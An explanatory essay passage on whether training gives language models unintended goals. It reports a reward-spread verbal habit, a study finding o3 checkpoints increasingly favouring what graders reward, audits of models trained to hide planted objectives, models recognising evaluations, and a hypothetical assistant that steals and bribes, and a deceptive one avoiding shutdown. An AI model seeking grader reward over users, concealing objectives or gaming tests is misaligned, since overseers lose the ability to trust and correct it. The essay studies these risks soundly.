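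This began as a wrong reward, since nobody had meant to reward mentions of goblins. But the habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, where that reward had never applied. It then reinforced itself, rather than correcting itself as Branwen would expect, because engineers reused some of the model's own answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures. Still, this was a verbal habit rather than a goal, and it was conspicuous enough that users and staff complained.

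Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, came closer to measuring a goal. They wanted to know whether a model does what its user or developer wants, or whatever it believes is rewarded by the grader, the program that scores its work. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one programming style and the developer prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used a style in 80 per cent of its programs when it believed graders liked it, and the second used the same style in 20 per cent when it believed graders disliked it, the gap would be 60 points in the grader's favour.

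They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. The gap tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed much less. In two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. These versions had received no safety training, and their beliefs about graders were planted. But the growing deference to the grader was not planted, so this is the strongest evidence here that training with ordinary reward can give a large model something like an unintended goal.

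### Searching for a planted objective

The inference also requires that nobody notices. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this by deliberately training a language model to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal that objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

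*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An automated investigator could question each model and make ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which drew out many samples of the model's writing, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better. Unlike the army in the tank story, though, the teams and the investigator knew there was something to find.

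A model's behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to its behaviour in use if it can recognise when it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time.

### How far the evidence reaches

| Step from tank to goal | Where researchers have observed it |
|---|---|
| A system passes its tests with the wrong criterion | Real classifiers, by accident |
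| An agent with a correct reward competently pursues something else | Games and simulations, mostly designed to produce it |
| A language model learns an unintended habit from reward and carries it into other settings | Released products, by accident |
| A language model increasingly favours what it thinks its grader rewards | Training versions of one large model, with planted beliefs |
| An unintended objective escapes a deliberate search | Models with planted objectives |
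| A powerful machine hides an unintended goal that it learned by accident and prevents people from correcting it | None of these studies |

The last step remains an analogy. Shah, Varma and colleagues illustrate it with a story about a programming assistant that learns to get people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write good code. Once the assistant is capable enough, it steals money and bribes people to click. They call the story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

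Their more general argument is that a machine with the intended goal and a deceptive one trying to avoid being shut down would behave identically in training, so they would get the same training scores. The army's held-out test failed for the same reason. But like Yudkowsky's count of possible rules, this argument shows only that the bad outcome is consistent with the data. Whether training would tend to produce the deceptive machine depends on which goals training favours. The best predictions of that so far are for agents choosing between coloured shapes in a maze.
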